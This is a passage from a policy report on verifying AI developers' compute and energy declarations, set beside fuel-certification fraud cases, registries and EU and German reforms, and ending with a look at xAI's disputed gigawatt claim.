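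The verifier can confirm a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it on trusted chips and comparing the results. An operator might submit results it never computed, so the verifier needs further tests to detect fabrication. Non-AI work needs its own checks, unless the operator moves it to ordinary processors.

### Three ways to do the subtraction

A verifier can fairly easily measure how long chips ran, but not how much arithmetic they did. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this.

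The *efficiency method* assumes that the operator programmed its chips well. The verifier works out how many chip-hours an efficient operator would have needed for the declared job:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Llama 3.1 405B shows how sensitive the result is. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and utilisation of up to 43%. With that top figure, the declared training explains

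(3.8 × 10^25) / (3.56 × 10^18 × 0.43) ≈ 24.8 million chip-hours

Meta used 30.84 million hours, so about 6 million, or a fifth, would look unexplained. At the same utilisation, those hours could have produced another 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, almost enough to train a second model at the EU's threshold. Hardware faults and training on long texts probably account for the gap. If the verifier assumed 35% utilisation instead, the gap would almost disappear, but a developer that achieved 43% could hide about a fifth of its work.

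Baker and colleagues prefer to assume utilisation close to the best that operators achieve in practice. They accept that this may cast suspicion on honest operators with inefficient code. The verifier could help these operators improve their code, perhaps with compensation.

The *power method* estimates the operations from electrical measurements:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

P is the chips' power draw in watts and e is the number of operations they perform per joule. The value of e is harder to determine because it changes with the type of arithmetic, the clock speed, the cooling and the age of the chip. A verifier may only be able to narrow the work down to a set of possible jobs, and an operator can use that uncertainty to underreport. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while another can do 200 of A or 100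 of B. An operator could run the more productive combination, 400 operations in total, but claim the less productive one and report only 200. The remedy is to require operators to account for the more productive combination whether or not they used it.

This method suits chips that answer users' questions better than chips in training, where repeated calculations complicate the comparison.

The *signature method* also counts chip-hours, but only those in which the operator's chips showed the declared job's pattern of power use and data traffic over time. The verifier records this pattern by running the job on similar chips. An operator might be able to fit the declared job into fewer hours while preserving the pattern, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to find out whether this would work.

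The signature method can supplement either the efficiency method or the power method, but those two cannot be combined for training because their cautious assumptions contradict each other. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart write that most of the approaches they cover need years of development.

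### A ledger for 100,000 chips

Suppose that a developer runs 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At full speed they could do

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The same chips provide 216 million chip-hours, which the developer might declare as follows (again with invented figures):

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training a large model | 110.0 |
| Training a smaller model | 8.4 |
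| Answering users | 60.0 |
| Research experiments | 21.6 |
| Switched off or under repair | 5.2 |
| Unexplained | 10.8 |
| Total | 216.0 |

At 40% utilisation, the unexplained 5% of hours is enough for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below California's 10^26. A verifier who applied the fuel auditors' 5% standard to this fleet could overlook a model that the EU classes as a systemic risk.

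The largest remainder that still rules out a hidden run is

tolerance = threshold / (maximum work × utilisation)

For this fleet, the tolerance is about 3% with the EU's threshold and about a third with California's. It shrinks as the fleet grows. Baker and colleagues estimate that leading AI development used on the order of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, and with 500,000 chips the tolerance for the EU's threshold is below 0.7%. Few of the measurements described above are likely to be that precise. Compute accounting therefore suits California's threshold much better than the EU's, at least for large operators.

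The length of the accounting period also matters. If a developer leaves 2% unexplained every quarter, each quarter's remainder is enough for only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but two quarters together exceed the EU's threshold. Because a training run can stop and resume, a developer could spread one across both quarters. A verifier would therefore have to carry unexplained hours into the next quarter, as fuel companies do with unsold certified oil.

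The ledger can also balance when its entries are wrong. The smaller model's 8.4 million hours correspond to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer records 2 million of them as time spent answering users, the model appears to have taken 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, and the total remains 216 million hours. This is equivalent to documenting fresh oil as used oil. It may be a more serious problem than secret runs for a regulator who wants an accurate figure for each model, because it requires no hidden work. Subtraction cannot reveal it, so detection depends on how well the verifier has checked the declared uses.

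An unexplained remainder does not prove a violation. Baker and colleagues recommend asking the operator to explain it, then examining the facility or team involved more closely. If doubts persist, the verifier could use more intrusive methods, and in extreme cases demand that the operator switch off some chips during the investigation.

### Oil in a tank and time on a chip

Written as rules, the two ledgers point in opposite directions:

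certified sales ≤ opening certified stock + conversion factor × certified deliveries

declared work ≥ nearly all the work the chips did

A fuel company gains by claiming too much certified fuel, so its auditor needs only an upper limit on what it can claim. If a depot sells certified oil as ordinary oil, it loses money and nobody else is harmed. A developer near a compute threshold gains by reporting too little, so its verifier needs an explanation for every missing hour of computing. That requires an accurate total, which a fuel auditor gets from a weighbridge.

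Computing time can't be stored like oil, so an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost. This simplifies the compute ledger in one respect, because there is no opening or closing stock to misstate and an operator can't borrow hours from next month to cover a shortfall. But it also leaves the verifier with nothing to measure afterwards. An auditor who distrusts the depot's closing figure can measure the oil in the tank, whereas a compute verifier in April has to rely on what the meters and job logs recorded in January.

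Chips are easier to track from their source than used cooking oil, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips, while the oil comes from huge numbers of kitchens. Scher and Thiergart consider the chip supply chain narrow enough to monitor and recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Each chip can also have its own identifier, which an inspector can look for years later, whereas oil in a tank has nothing comparable.

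Such a register would be easiest to start with new chips. Verifiers would have to find older chips through sales records, declarations and inspections, and there are already many of them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

Neither ledger can reveal what nobody entered in it. If a truck makes an unrecorded delivery of oil at night and another takes the same amount away before morning, the depot's books still balance. A developer's books also balance if it trains a model on chips at an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared chips as a separate task, because even perfect accounting at the known sites would not help find them.

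Separate ledgers for each site work well for oil but could mislead a compute verifier. RSB forbids companies to transfer claims between ledgers, so they cannot cover one site's shortfall with another's surplus. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let several clusters of around 5,000 chips carry out one large run. If the 100,000 chips in the example were split among 20 such clusters, each would have an unexplained 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which looks harmless. A verifier would notice the total of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP only by adding up all 20 ledgers.

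Scher and Thiergart also describe something close to physical segregation. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. A verifier could then exclude those chips' hours from the search for a hidden training run without knowing what the chips computed. The operator would lose some flexibility, because the limits might also rule out permitted work with images or video.

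### Clean electricity by certificate

A developer can report how much electricity it used or how clean the electricity was, and these claims need different bookkeeping. A meter at the data centre measures the physical amount used, and the utility's bills provide a separate record of it. The AI Act requires only the amount, so renewable certificates do not change the reported figure.

Claims about clean electricity use book and claim. Wind farms and coal plants feed the same grid, and nobody can direct a wind farm's output to a particular chip, so the wind farm receives certificates for what it generates, and a buyer cancels them against its own consumption. In the EU, these certificates are called guarantees of origin. AIB's *Input in the Public Consultation on ISCC EU System Document* (2025), from the association of the bodies that issue them, describes the guarantee of origin as the official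 instrument for disclosing where energy comes from.

The two methods can give very different results. Meta's figure for emissions from training Llama 3.1 405B is 8,930 tonnes based on the local grid and zero after counting its renewable purchases. Both figures cover the same electricity use, so a reader who sees only the zero cannot tell how much electricity the training used.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of accounting rules for corporate emissions, allows companies to publish both numbers. Its category for purchased electricity, Scope 2, has a location-based method, which uses the grid average, and a market-based method, which takes account of contracts and certificates. Certificates currently need to match consumption only over a year. As OneStop ESG explains, a company can buy certificates for electricity generated in June, set them against its December consumption and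 report zero emissions.

The Protocol's proposed revision would require companies, unless exempt, to match their consumption hour by hour. The share that counts as matched would then be

matched share = Σ min(c, g) / Σ c

where c is the electricity consumed in an hour and g is the certified generation in the same hour. Take a data centre that draws a steady 10 megawatts, or 240 megawatt-hours a day, and buys certificates from a solar farm that produces 30 megawatts for eight hours. The totals are equal, so the data centre is 100% renewable by today's rules. Hour by hour, it can count only 10 megawatts during each of the eight sunny hours, which comes to 80 megawatt-hours, or a third. If Llama's training had been matched in the same way, two-thirds of its 8,930 tonnes would remain, or about 5,950.

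This rule suits training runs poorly because they continue day and night for weeks. A second proposed requirement, *deliverability*, would make companies buy certificates from generators on a grid connected to their own.

The new rules are not final. According to GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, a technical working group recommended the proposals and the Protocol's standards board approved them for consultation. The consultation ran from October 2025 to 31 January 2026, and GHG Protocol published its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) on 29 July. According to STX Group's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 revision* (2026), nearly 1,100 responses came from 56 countries, and respondents disagreed about how best to clean up electricity grids. Some want strict rules that steer companies' money towards new clean power where and when the grid needs it most. STX Group,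 which trades certificates, says respondents generally want more accuracy, "but not at any cost".

Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that the Protocol would hold a second consultation later in 2026 and expected to publish the new standard in 2027. The proposals also include exemptions for smaller organisations, a clause for existing contracts and a phased start. AI companies with long-term power contracts could presumably use that clause to keep some of their claims under the old rules for years.

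The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation each hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google already tracks clean energy by the hour with *granular certificates*. An outside auditor could compare these certificates with a data centre's hourly meter readings, which is not possible with annual certificates.

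### How registries try to prevent double claims

Under book and claim, the amount of fuel in a company's tanks doesn't limit what it can sell. The only safeguard against selling the same saving twice is a *registry*, a database that creates a certificate for a batch, records each change of owner, and permanently cancels (*retires*) the certificate once someone claims the saving.

Under CORSIA, airlines base their claims on purchasing and blending records. According to Norazmi and Schneider, an airline may claim fuel that went into another airline's aircraft, and the fuel can be used anywhere in the world as long as the reporting meets CORSIA's requirements. Without a common record, two airlines could claim the same batch.

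Norazmi and Schneider distinguish double issuance, where a batch receives more than one set of certificates, from double claiming, where more than one party uses the same saving. A single registry can prevent both among its own users. But if a producer enters a batch of 1,000 tonnes in two registries and sells each set of certificates to a different airline, each registry shows 1,000 tonnes issued and 1,000 retired, and its records balance.

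That risk is real. Norazmi and Schneider list 11 systems, run by governments, certification schemes, an oil company and others, and say the links between them are still poor. They work for IATA, which founded the non-profit behind one of the 11, a global registry launched in April 2025. So they have an interest in recommending a central system, though the problem they describe would exist even if they had no such interest.

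Some double counting is deliberate. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol counts the emissions from burning jet fuel as direct emissions of the airline and as indirect emissions of a company whose staff were on board. Both can report a saving from one batch of SAF, provided no other airline does. Norazmi and Schneider complain that the Protocol does not recognise book and claim for SAF, which discourages corporate buyers, although its electricity rules have long accepted certificates. The Protocol is working on a separate method that covers SAF certificates, and Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* reports that this method will become part of the revised standards.

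Certificates of this kind cannot work for training compute. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so a saving in one place can make up for emissions in another. But a compute threshold concerns what a particular model may be able to do, and paying a competitor to leave its chips idle would not make a developer's own model any less capable.

A registry could still help when developers rent chips. The danger with fuel is that two airlines claim the same batch, whereas hours on rented chips might go unreported because the cloud company records them as sold and the developer leaves them out of its total. If the cloud company and the developer both had to record the same job number, a verifier could match their entries, much as a batch number links an airline's claim to a producer's records.

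## How has false fuel passed certification?

Ledgers and registries work only if the first entry about a batch is true. It can be false in four main ways:

| Kind of failure | Example | Fuel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel that never existed | Clean Green Fuel, United States | Biodiesel | Owner convicted |
| Unused oil sold as waste | Chinese exports to Germany | Biodiesel | EU could not confirm fraud |
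| One batch claimed twice | E-biofuels, United States | Biodiesel | Executives convicted |
| Wrong emissions value | No clear public case | | |

None of these cases involved jet fuel. The two American cases involved government fuel credits rather than ISCC certificates. The Chinese case is closer to aviation because ISCC certified the supply chain and biodiesel producers use the same waste oils as SAF producers.

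### Fuel and producers that did not exist

American refiners must hand in a set number of renewable fuel credits each year, which they can buy separately from the fuel. In 2013, a federal court in Maryland sentenced the owner of Clean Green Fuel to more than 12 years in prison for selling about $9 million in credits for biodiesel the company never made. The refiners that had bought the credits had to replace them.

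Between 2009 and 2012, E-biofuels, a company in Indiana, bought biodiesel for which other companies had already claimed credits, then resold it as its own new production with a second set of credits. The fuel was real, so a laboratory would have found nothing wrong with it. But an auditor could in principle have noticed that the plant bought too little fat to make the amount of fuel it sold.

The closest European parallel to Clean Green Fuel is a certified producer in the United Arab Emirates. On 6 May 2025, Germany's BLE announced that it had permanently blocked the company from its biofuel database for issuing fraudulent proofs of sustainability. The company supposedly made renewable diesel by treating oils with hydrogen, the process most SAF refineries use. BLE had a "strong suspicion" that the producer did not exist, according to S&P Global's *German biofuels regulator links two companies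 to certification fraud* (2025). The producer's papers from the Emirates did not match the Hong Kong address in its audit. BLE also doubted the existence of the Dutch company that first received all the proofs, though that company still had a valid ISCC certificate.

BLE did not name the producer, but S&P Global matched it to a company that a Latvian audit firm had certified in September 2024. Four months after that certification, ISCC suspended the producer for 48 months because it had not cooperated with integrity checks. The audit firm's chief executive said that the firm always followed ISCC's procedures and had not known about the problem. ISCC requires an individual audit of every processing plant, so this fraud passed one of the system's stricter checks.

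The buyers may still have received real diesel. Under mass balance, the papers normally come with a delivery of some kind, so a fictitious refinery could provide a false origin for fuel that someone else made. Clean Green Fuel needed no fuel because it could sell the credits alone.

Errors in emissions values are harder to find in public records. Some follow from a false origin, since palm oil passed off as used cooking oil also gets that oil's lower emissions value. A producer could also enter false figures for its gas or electricity use. An auditor would have to check those figures against bills and meter readings, because the fuel and delivery papers would look normal.

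### The dispute over Chinese biodiesel

In March 2023, Germany notified the European Commission of suspected fraud in biodiesel from China. The Commission then had to decide whether Germany could count the fuel towards its renewable energy targets. ENGINE's *Germany urges deeper probe into fraudulent biofuel supply chains in China* (2025) reports that the complaint concerned false certification and labelling, and that ISCC had certified the Chinese companies involved, from production to export. The examination covered April 2022 to December 2024. According to the Commission's statement, republished by EU Reporter, officials gathered information from many parties and reviewed ISCC's audit reports.

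By March 2025, an EU committee was discussing action against ISCC. EU countries normally have to accept certificates from any recognised scheme, but industry participants told Argus that a draft would suspend this duty for ISCC's waste-based biofuel certificates for two and a half years. The discussions centred on giving individual countries more choice, so a country could presumably have kept accepting the certificates.

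ISCC replied that the plan had no legal basis and singled it out unfairly, even though it had supported the investigations. ISCC also warned that other schemes could not fill the gap and that fuel suppliers would struggle to meet their quotas, according to Argus' *ISCC aware of EU talks on certification recognition* (2025). The European Biodiesel Board, which represents EU producers, said a suspension would affect thousands of companies.

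ISCC had an obvious interest in this argument, but a regulator that relies on one large scheme can't easily suspend it without also cutting off honest suppliers. In April, a source told ENGINE that the Commission might instead ask ISCC to clean up selected high-risk supply chains.

In a May draft of its conclusions, the Commission described "serious irregularities in the way ISCC and certification bodies performed their activities", but said it did not have enough proof to call the case fraud with certainty. Germany could request more information from the Chinese suppliers.

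The Commission's final conclusion, in July 2025, used milder language. It had found "some systemic weaknesses" in how auditors worked but could not confirm fraud, and it left Germany free to investigate further. It did not announce a suspension of ISCC. It said the existing rules could deal with many of the cases if audit firms applied them correctly and consistently, and that it might require schemes to adopt fraud prevention plans.

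The Commission did not clear the exporters. It had relied largely on audit reports, and a careless audit makes fraud easier and leaves less evidence of it. An investigator who reads a poor report two years later can tell that the auditor skipped a check but not what the check would have found, and by then the fuel has usually been burned.

The Commission's examination does not establish that sellers use forged proofs to pass off imported palm oil as used cooking oil, though this may well be true of some shipments. Some German politicians treat the claim as settled, as in one paper in the Bundestag's records.

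Inspections were sparse in places. Transport & Environment reported in December 2024 that only 9% of ISCC-certified collecting points for used cooking oil in Europe's three largest foreign suppliers had been audited in person. If "collecting points" includes restaurants, ISCC's rules would produce a low share, because small kitchens get no routine visits. If it means only the collectors, auditors were ignoring a requirement to visit them every year.

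### Why the buyers' claims stood

ISCC withdrew the certificates of some Chinese suppliers, but the proofs of sustainability already issued for their fuel remained valid. Withdrawal stops a company from issuing new proofs, but buyers can keep using the old ones to claim emissions savings unless the law also cancels them.

BLE did something similar in the Emirates case. It froze the producer's proofs during the investigation, then released them when it announced the fraud, to protect users' confidence. Most traders had expected the fuel to lose its status. A Dutch broker told S&P Global that the decision should push prices down because the supply would stay on the market.

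German law has a good-faith rule that prevents authorities from withdrawing a proof after it has been issued, even if they discover fraud. The argument for the rule is that buyers checked the seller's certificate, as they were supposed to, and had no way to inspect a refinery abroad. They may also have resold the fuel at a price that depended on the proof.

The rule also harms honest producers. Suppose suppliers must deliver 100,000 tonnes of waste-based fuel, and their claims for 10,000 of those tonnes are false. If the authority cancels those claims, the suppliers have to buy another 10,000 tonnes. If the claims stand, the quota has produced only 90,000 tonnes of real waste fuel, and honest producers have lost the sale of the other 10,000. The European Biodiesel Board complained that the outcome of the Chinese case left honest companies unprotected.

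Buyers of Clean Green Fuel's credits got no such protection. They had to replace the credits, which kept the American quota intact at the expense of companies that had not committed the fraud. The American approach gives buyers a strong financial reason to investigate a suspiciously cheap supplier, which they mostly lack under the German rule.

### What a laboratory can detect

The radiocarbon test that RSB requires of some refineries can reveal fossil diesel in a biofuel, but not fresh oil in used oil. Half of a dead plant's carbon-14, the radioactive form of carbon that the test measures, decays in about 5,730 years:

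share remaining = 2^(−t / 5,730)

where t is the time in years. After a year, more than 99.98% remains, so a week in a restaurant's fryer makes no measurable difference.

Neste, a Finnish company that makes renewable diesel and SAF, makes this point in its comments on a draft EU regulation from May 2026. It adds that testing everything would cost a lot to catch a small minority of cases, and it recommends radiocarbon tests for investigating particular suspicions. Neste would pay some of the cost of testing everything, but its description of the test is correct.

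Other tests detect the chemical changes that frying causes, such as a rise in free fatty acids. They may help while the oil is still in the collector's tank, before treatment with hydrogen turns the fats into hydrocarbons and removes most traces of frying. But a cheat can make fresh oil resemble used oil by heating it or adding heavily used oil, and genuine waste from a kitchen that changes its oil often will look nearly fresh. Neste says that there are no well-established methods yet for analysing the composition of raw materials, and it wants the EU to define which tests and results count before auditors have to use them.

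Mass balance also complicates testing, because the buyer may receive different molecules from the ones the producer certified. If a producer feeds certified plant-based gas into a pipeline full of fossil gas, a distant customer with valid papers may get almost no plant carbon. Eurogas therefore objects to a radiocarbon test that the draft would require for some imported liquefied gas. Its members would benefit from dropping the test, but an honest seller could fail it. An honest seller's jet fuel could also fail if it were tested after being stored in a shared tank.

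### Comparing exports with the available oil

Investigators can also ask whether a country could have collected as much used oil as it exports. The calculation is simple:

unexplained exports = exports − imports − largest plausible collection

Suppose a country has 30 million people who each use 20 kilograms of cooking oil a year, or 600,000 tonnes in total. People eat much of it and pour some down the drain. If collectors can recover 10% to 30%, the country has 60,000 to 180,000 tonnes of used oil to sell. If it exports 300,000 tonnes and imports 50,000, at least 70,000 tonnes of the exports are unexplained, even if collectors recover the full 30% and none of the used oil is consumed at home.

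This is evidence against the country's total, but it doesn't identify the company that cheated. The check also misses a lot of fraud. If collectors in this country really gathered 60,000 tonnes, sellers could add another 120,000 tonnes of fresh oil before the total passed the plausible maximum. A better estimate of the recovery rate would narrow that gap, but the rate depends on what thousands of kitchens do with their oil.

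S&P Global reports that lobby groups have raised concerns about biofuel shipments to Europe from China, Malaysia and Indonesia, which seemed to exceed what those countries could produce. The European Biodiesel Board, whose members compete with the imports, has pointed to an "abnormal" increase in the supply of waste materials, according to Agence Europe's *EBB puts forward proposals to ensure that only sustainable biofuels contribute*. Fast growth is weaker evidence of fraud than shipments larger than a country could produce, because higher prices give honest collectors a reason to collect used cooking oil from more restaurants.

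The draft EU regulation would help with such checks by requiring certification schemes to publish summary data by country. Neste objects that in a country with a single producer, the summary would reveal that company's output and raw materials. It proposes merging the data for those countries into larger regions. That would protect trade secrets, but it could also hide an impossible total for one country.

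### The warnings of 2016

Many of these weaknesses were known long before the Chinese case. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU system for the certification of sustainable biofuels* (2016) concludes that the system was "not fully reliable". The Court found that the European Commission had recognised schemes that lacked proper procedures for verifying that waste fuel was made from waste.

The Commission had approved schemes by reviewing their documents and did not supervise them afterwards, so it could not know whether they applied the rules they had submitted. It had no system of its own for complaints about violations, and it did not check how schemes handled the complaints they received. In some schemes, a few companies controlled the governing bodies.

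The Court also warned that official statistics might overstate the amount of sustainable fuel, because countries could report fuel whose sustainability nobody had verified. The law at the time made false waste claims especially attractive because it counted waste-based fuel twice. A country could in theory meet its 10% target for renewable transport energy with 5% waste-based fuel. In 2014, fuel eligible for double counting made up around 20% of reported biofuel use.

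The Court recommended better evidence of the origin of waste, supervision of the schemes' actual work, and a common EU definition of waste. Its findings concern an older directive, which the EU has since rewritten along with the certification rules. Even so, nine years after the Court's findings, the Commission again described systemic weaknesses in audits.

### A database for every batch

The EU's main technical remedy is the Union Database for Biofuels, which is meant to record each batch and its changes of owner. A company that sold the same batch to two customers would have to enter it twice in the same database. Auditors could also compare the seller's records with the buyer's, which is why the head of the Latvian audit firm called for the database to become fully operational.

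The database can't show whether the first entry is true. The Commission planned to extend tracking back to where the raw material originates, which would at least let someone compare a restaurant's recorded deliveries with its size.

In July 2025, the Commission said that the database worked and that more companies were using it, but that its success depended on use being mandatory. The date for making it mandatory has moved repeatedly. According to Argus' *EU mulls retroactive measures under biofuels database* (2025), the Commission had hoped to complete the necessary legal act by the end of June. The draft published that month lacked only the date on which use would become mandatory, and in October the Commission was aiming for the end of the year. In August 2026, Eurogas was still complaining of delays. A German draft law from the same month would require companies to use the database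 once it is operational.

Neste supports the database but doesn't want auditors to see a company's entire trading history. It also opposes a requirement to upload customs documents, which it says add nothing to traceability. This second objection is weak, because customs documents could give an investigator a record from outside the certification system and might expose a shipment that never crossed the border. They would be less useful for detecting relabelled oil, because the shipment would be real.

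### Cancelling proofs after the fuel is sold

The Commission's revision of Regulation 2022/996, the EU's certification rulebook, may also allow proofs to be cancelled retroactively. Informal discussions in 2025 included a provision to cancel proofs when a company anywhere in the supply chain lost its certification, even if a buyer had already used the proof to meet a national quota.

The Commission missed its target of early 2026 for the revised text. In a document from that spring, in the files of the Council of the EU, the Commission said it expected the review by the end of the year. The regulation was still a draft in August 2026, and there seem to be no reports of its adoption since.

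Under the May 2026 draft, as Neste describes it, an auditor who finds a critical breach would have to annul all potentially affected proofs the audited company had issued since its previous audit. A depot that sells 1,000 tonnes of certified oil a quarter could have issued proofs for 4,000 tonnes between annual audits. The refineries that bought the oil might then have to replace the fuel made from it. The draft also provides for annulment after some less serious breaches, classed as major.

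Neste accepts retroactive penalties in principle but wants three limits on annulling proofs. It wants annulment only for critical breaches, because a major breach can come from human error or a computer fault that doesn't affect the fuel. It wants annulment to cover only the volumes confirmed to be affected. It also wants a court or public authority to decide formally, because auditors who annul proofs themselves could be sued by the companies that lose money and might hesitate to act.

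Neste is right about the auditors' position, since a private firm would be cancelling its own client's past sales. But requiring confirmed volumes could make the rule nearly useless. In the Chinese case, the Commission could not confirm fraud after more than two years of work. If authorities must meet that standard for each batch, most proofs from a dishonest company will remain valid. A public authority could instead decide on weaker evidence and give buyers a right to appeal.

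Eurogas wants clear triggers for annulling proofs, such as proven fraud. It argues that companies will avoid long-term contracts if a proof they bought in good faith can later become invalid. Eurogas and Neste also oppose more frequent audits, which Eurogas says would take place every six months instead of every year. These would cost more but reduce the risk to buyers, because an auditor could annul only six months of proofs.

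Corrections to AI compute figures could create similar problems under the AI Act's one-third rule for companies that modify another firm's model. Suppose the original developer tells a company that training its model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 27% of that figure, to modify it. If the developer later corrects its figure to 2 × 10^25, the share rises to 40%, above the one-third threshold. The company relied on the original figure in good faith, just as a refinery relies on a collector's proof. A regulator would have to decide whether the company had a provider's duties from the start.

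### More visits to the source

The draft regulation would also make it harder to add false oil at the start of the supply chain. It would lower the threshold at which sites that produce waste need an on-site audit from five tonnes a month to one. A restaurant reaches one tonne with about 36 litres of used oil a day, so many more kitchens would need an audit. For some materials, auditors could no longer check a group of sites by visiting only a sample of them.

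Neste and Eurogas both call individual restaurant audits disproportionate. A restaurant could exceed the threshold one month and fall below it the next. Eurogas proposes keeping self-declarations and sampling for small sites, with checks on whether their volumes are plausible. This might work if auditors made those checks, but it resembles the system that failed to settle doubts about Chinese fuel.

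For groups that supply high-risk materials, the audit sample would have to include the square root of the number of members and cover at least 25% of the group's volume. For 400 farms of equal size, the square-root rule requires 20 visits and the volume rule requires 100. Neste proposes 15%, which would require 60. The volume rule is more useful where a few members supply most of the material, because auditors can reach 25% by visiting the few sites where fraud would matter most.

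### Germany acts on its own

Germany has moved ahead of the EU. In August 2026, its government sent the Commission a draft that would end good-faith protection and let authorities revoke proofs retroactively in cases of fraud, Argus reported in *Germany sends biofuel certificate change proposal to EU* (2026). The cabinet approved the change that autumn. Verbio, a biofuel producer that expects to benefit, said in its 29 October statement *Kabinettsbeschluss* (2026) that the decision ended the protection.

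Proofs from the disputed Chinese shipments will probably remain valid. Argus reported that an earlier ministry draft would keep existing proofs valid, along with any issued within four weeks of the new rules taking effect, while later proofs would lose their protection.

The German rules also require auditors to take samples and send them to an accredited laboratory when they see signs of a breach during a visit. Plant operators must provide full documentation on request. Biofuels International's *UFOP welcomes Cabinet’s move to strengthen biofuel fraud prevention* (2026) describes these measures from the viewpoint of UFOP, the German farm lobby, whose members grow crops that compete with imported waste oil. A sample from a collector's tank preserves evidence that would otherwise be lost when the oil is refined. Testing it can settle a dispute about fossil content, but may not settle one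 about palm oil until laboratories agree on a test for used oil.

In April 2026 the Bundestag passed a separate bill that deals with access to producers, as UFOP reports in *German Parliament sets clear guidelines for climate protection in transportation*. Under the bill, fuel can't count towards the national quota for cutting transport emissions without confirmation of an on-site inspection by the competent authority, according to UFOP's *Amendment to GHG Quota Act sets precedent for fraud prevention* (2026). The bill also ends double counting, which removes one incentive to label oil as waste. Aviation fuel is exempt from this quota, according to Argus' *German cabinet passes EU RED III* (2025), so a supplier that sells only jet fuel doesn't face the inspection condition.

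Official inspections should work best against invented producers. An inspector sent to the supposed refinery in the Emirates would have found no refinery there. Relabelled oil is harder for inspectors to catch, because they would see a real refinery processing real oil, and a collector elsewhere would have made the false statement months earlier.

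## Which figures in a compute or energy report could an outsider check?

A false compute figure is harder to spot than a fuel claim that names a nonexistent refinery. It is also harder to guess whether the figure is too high or too low. Fuel sellers gain on every tonne by overstating its emissions savings, so auditors know to look for values that are too good. An AI developer's motive depends on who will read the figure. The developer gains by reporting less compute to a regulator when it is close to a legal threshold, but more compute to investors, because a bigger computer suggests better models to come. It gains by reporting less energy to a public worried about emissions and electricity prices.

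These motives can conflict. A company that has told investors about a gigawatt of chips would have trouble telling its neighbours that it uses only a quarter of that power, so outsiders can learn something by comparing what it tells each audience.

### xAI's gigawatt

In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online*. But Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling capacity. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site can't run for long at more power than its cooling can handle.

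The estimate came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres. Epoch's *Colossus 2* page now puts the site at 239 megawatts of *IT power* (the power for servers and network equipment, without cooling) in January, 490 in April and 946 in June. Epoch revised the page after SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, filed a prospectus for its share sale, so the later figures aren't independent of the company. The figure of 350 megawatts of cooling is independent, and the prospectus supports it. The prospectus gives 210 megawatts for the site's first cluster and 220 for the second, which Epoch dates to April.

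Spending is another clue to a site's power capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of a site's total power. SpaceX reports in its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, that capital spending for its AI business was $12.7 billion in 2025, the year construction at Colossus 2 began. That is less than half the typical cost of a gigawatt, though the company may have leased chips or paid for some of them later.

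The same prospectus says xAI's two Memphis sites together provide about 1.0 gigawatt, and it still calls xAI the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. No one seems to have publicly corrected the January claim, and no court or regulator seems to have ruled on it.

That dispute is about a site's capacity. There seems to be no documented case of a developer misstating a model's training compute or energy use to an authority, or publicly correcting such a figure. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the figures are right, because few people outside the companies could have found a mistake.

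### Who holds the evidence

| Figure | Who has the evidence | Independent record today | What stays unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Data-centre owner | Sales and shipping papers, satellite estimates | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Chip-hours | Developer | Cloud company's bills, if it rents | Hours on its own chips |
| Utilisation | Developer | None | The true average |
| Model size and training data | Developer | The model file, if public, shows the size | Number of training tokens |
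| Purpose of each workload | Developer | None | Which model an hour of computing served |
| Rented capacity | Cloud company and developer | Each side's books, against the other's | Rentals from companies nobody asked |
| Metered power | Utility and site owner | Utility's meter and bills | Each model's share |
| Cooling overhead | Site owner | Visible cooling equipment, roughly | The average during a particular run |
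| Grid location | Site owner | Permits and satellite images | Which site a run used |

Outside records are best for the physical figures in the lower part of the table and worst for the model-specific figures, which the law requires.

### Electricity, cooling and location

Utility meters and bills already exist, and they are good evidence because the utility loses money if the meter reads too low and the customer loses money if it reads too high.

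A site's electricity bill doesn't cover power that the site generates for itself. At Colossus 1, xAI's older Memphis site, a document from the city's utility showed 150 megawatts of grid power in May 2025. The site originally had a permit for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photos showed 35 at the peak, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. An auditor there would have needed the gas bills too. This could become a common problem. In *How AI is powered* (2026), the campaign group Better Data Center Project counts 177 gigawatts of gas capacity that companies plan to build specifically for data centres.

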